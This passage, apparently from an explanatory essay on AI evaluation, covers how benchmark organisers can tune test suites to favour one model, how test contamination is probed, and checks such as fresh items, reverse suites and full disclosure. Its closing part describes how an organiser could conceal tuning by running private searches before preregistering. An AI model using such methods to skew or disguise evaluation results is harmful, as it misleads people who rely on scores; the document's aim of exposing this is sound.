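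A developer can train an AI model on a published suite, but LKH can't be trained this way unless someone rewrites it. Such training could cancel a disadvantage that an organiser built into the suite, or give the model an advantage on a fair one. To look for signs of such training, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models managed this for about one question in four, but their accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct. Familiarity with the questions therefore doesn't seem to explain their high scores, although a model can sometimes guess a question from distinctive options, or know one that it fails to reconstruct.

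Keeping the items private prevents most of this, but then it matters who can see them. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. OpenAI therefore knows more about the test than the competitors it is compared with, though this doesn't show that it trained on the problems.

### What people take a result to mean

Bossek and colleagues label their sets "easy for EAX" and "easy for LKH" and describe the work as mainly a feasibility study, so readers are unlikely to mistake either set for a fair sample of delivery routes. AI evaluations, by contrast, are usually named after a subject, such as mathematics or medicine, and readers take the score as a measure of ability in that subject. Yang and Wang add that researchers tend to treat models with similar scores as interchangeable.

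That assumption can fail badly. Yang and Wang had eight language models grade the essays from a trial of a school literacy programme. The programme's estimated effect was 0.44 with human grading, but between 0.19 and 0.35 with model grading, depending on the model.

This difference probably does the most to make a tuned suite misleading. The organiser doesn't have to falsify a score or make up a question, because the harm comes from readers applying a result from selected items to the whole subject. Labelling the suite honestly would remove most of the deception, even if the items stayed the same.

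The experiments that deliberately opened such gaps between AI models have been demonstrations. Dubrovsky and colleagues, who believe they were the first to state the problem of selective attacks on language models, named their targets and published the altered questions. Someone using the same method to sell a product would do neither. The result would look to outsiders much like an ordinary choice of favourable benchmarks, so a lack of exposed cases would be weak evidence that nobody is doing this.

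### Checks that could expose a tuned suite

An inspector can start by making new items using the organiser's stated method, with the same sources, subjects and difficulty, and without looking at any model's answers. If the organiser secretly picked the original items by their results, the favoured model's lead should shrink on the new ones. Chen tried and failed to predict the winner from the question, which suggests that this check would work well against item-by-item selection.

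It needs plenty of items, however. For two models that are nearly level, the typical error in the measured lead is about

√(share of items that only one model gets right ÷ number of items).

If that share is 20%, the error is 4.5 points with 100 new items and 2.2 points with 400. An inspector would need about 320 items to detect an unearned lead of 5 points with reasonable confidence, and about 2,000 to detect one of 2 points, even if the published lead had no error of its own. If the recipe itself favours one model, adding items will not help, because new agentic tasks would favour Claude just as the old ones did.

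A reverse suite tests how large a lead the same method can give the rival. The inspector keeps the pool, budget and procedure but swaps the target and the rival. In the earlier pool of 1,000 questions, A's supporter built a 400-item suite on which A led by 20 points. B's supporter could build a suite of the same size on which B led by 35 points, because there are 140 questions that only B answers correctly and 80 that only A does. Anyone who saw both suites would realise that A's lead was no evidence that A was better.

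Searches for tests that favour A and tests that favour B can differ in their results, and the difference can be informative, as it was when evolved maps hurt LKH far more than EAX. But the check depends on a fair pool. If the organiser has already removed B's best subjects, the search for tests that favour B will find little, and A will seem to dominate. A poor search method could produce the same result.

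Testing newer models, or others from the same developers, shows whether the lead depends on the quirks of one version. The search has never run these models, so an advantage that came from an odd word or a lucky answer should mostly disappear, while an advantage for a whole family will remain. Models from one developer make somewhat more similar errors. In Chen's easier mix, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families, and on MMLU-Pro the two figures were almost equal. A lead that survives could therefore reflect a real strength of the family or a bias in the suite, and this test can't distinguish between them. A lost lead wouldn't prove tuning either, since the rival's new version may have improved. If the suite is public, the newer models may also have trained on it.

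Finally, the organiser can disclose how the items were chosen. A useful disclosure would include the whole pool, the selection rule, the models whose answers influenced it, and every model's result on every item, including rejected items. Others could then recompute the ranking under different rules and count how many items separate the leaders. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* notes that comparable benchmarks don't seem to report that number.

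Disclosure can't reveal trials that the organiser leaves out. Registering the rule before the experiment, as Chen did for the main tests, stops an organiser from changing it after seeing the official results, but the organiser can still run trials before registering. They could run a search that needs little compute, such as AutoBencher, many times in private, and then register the settings and random seed that had put the model they favoured first.
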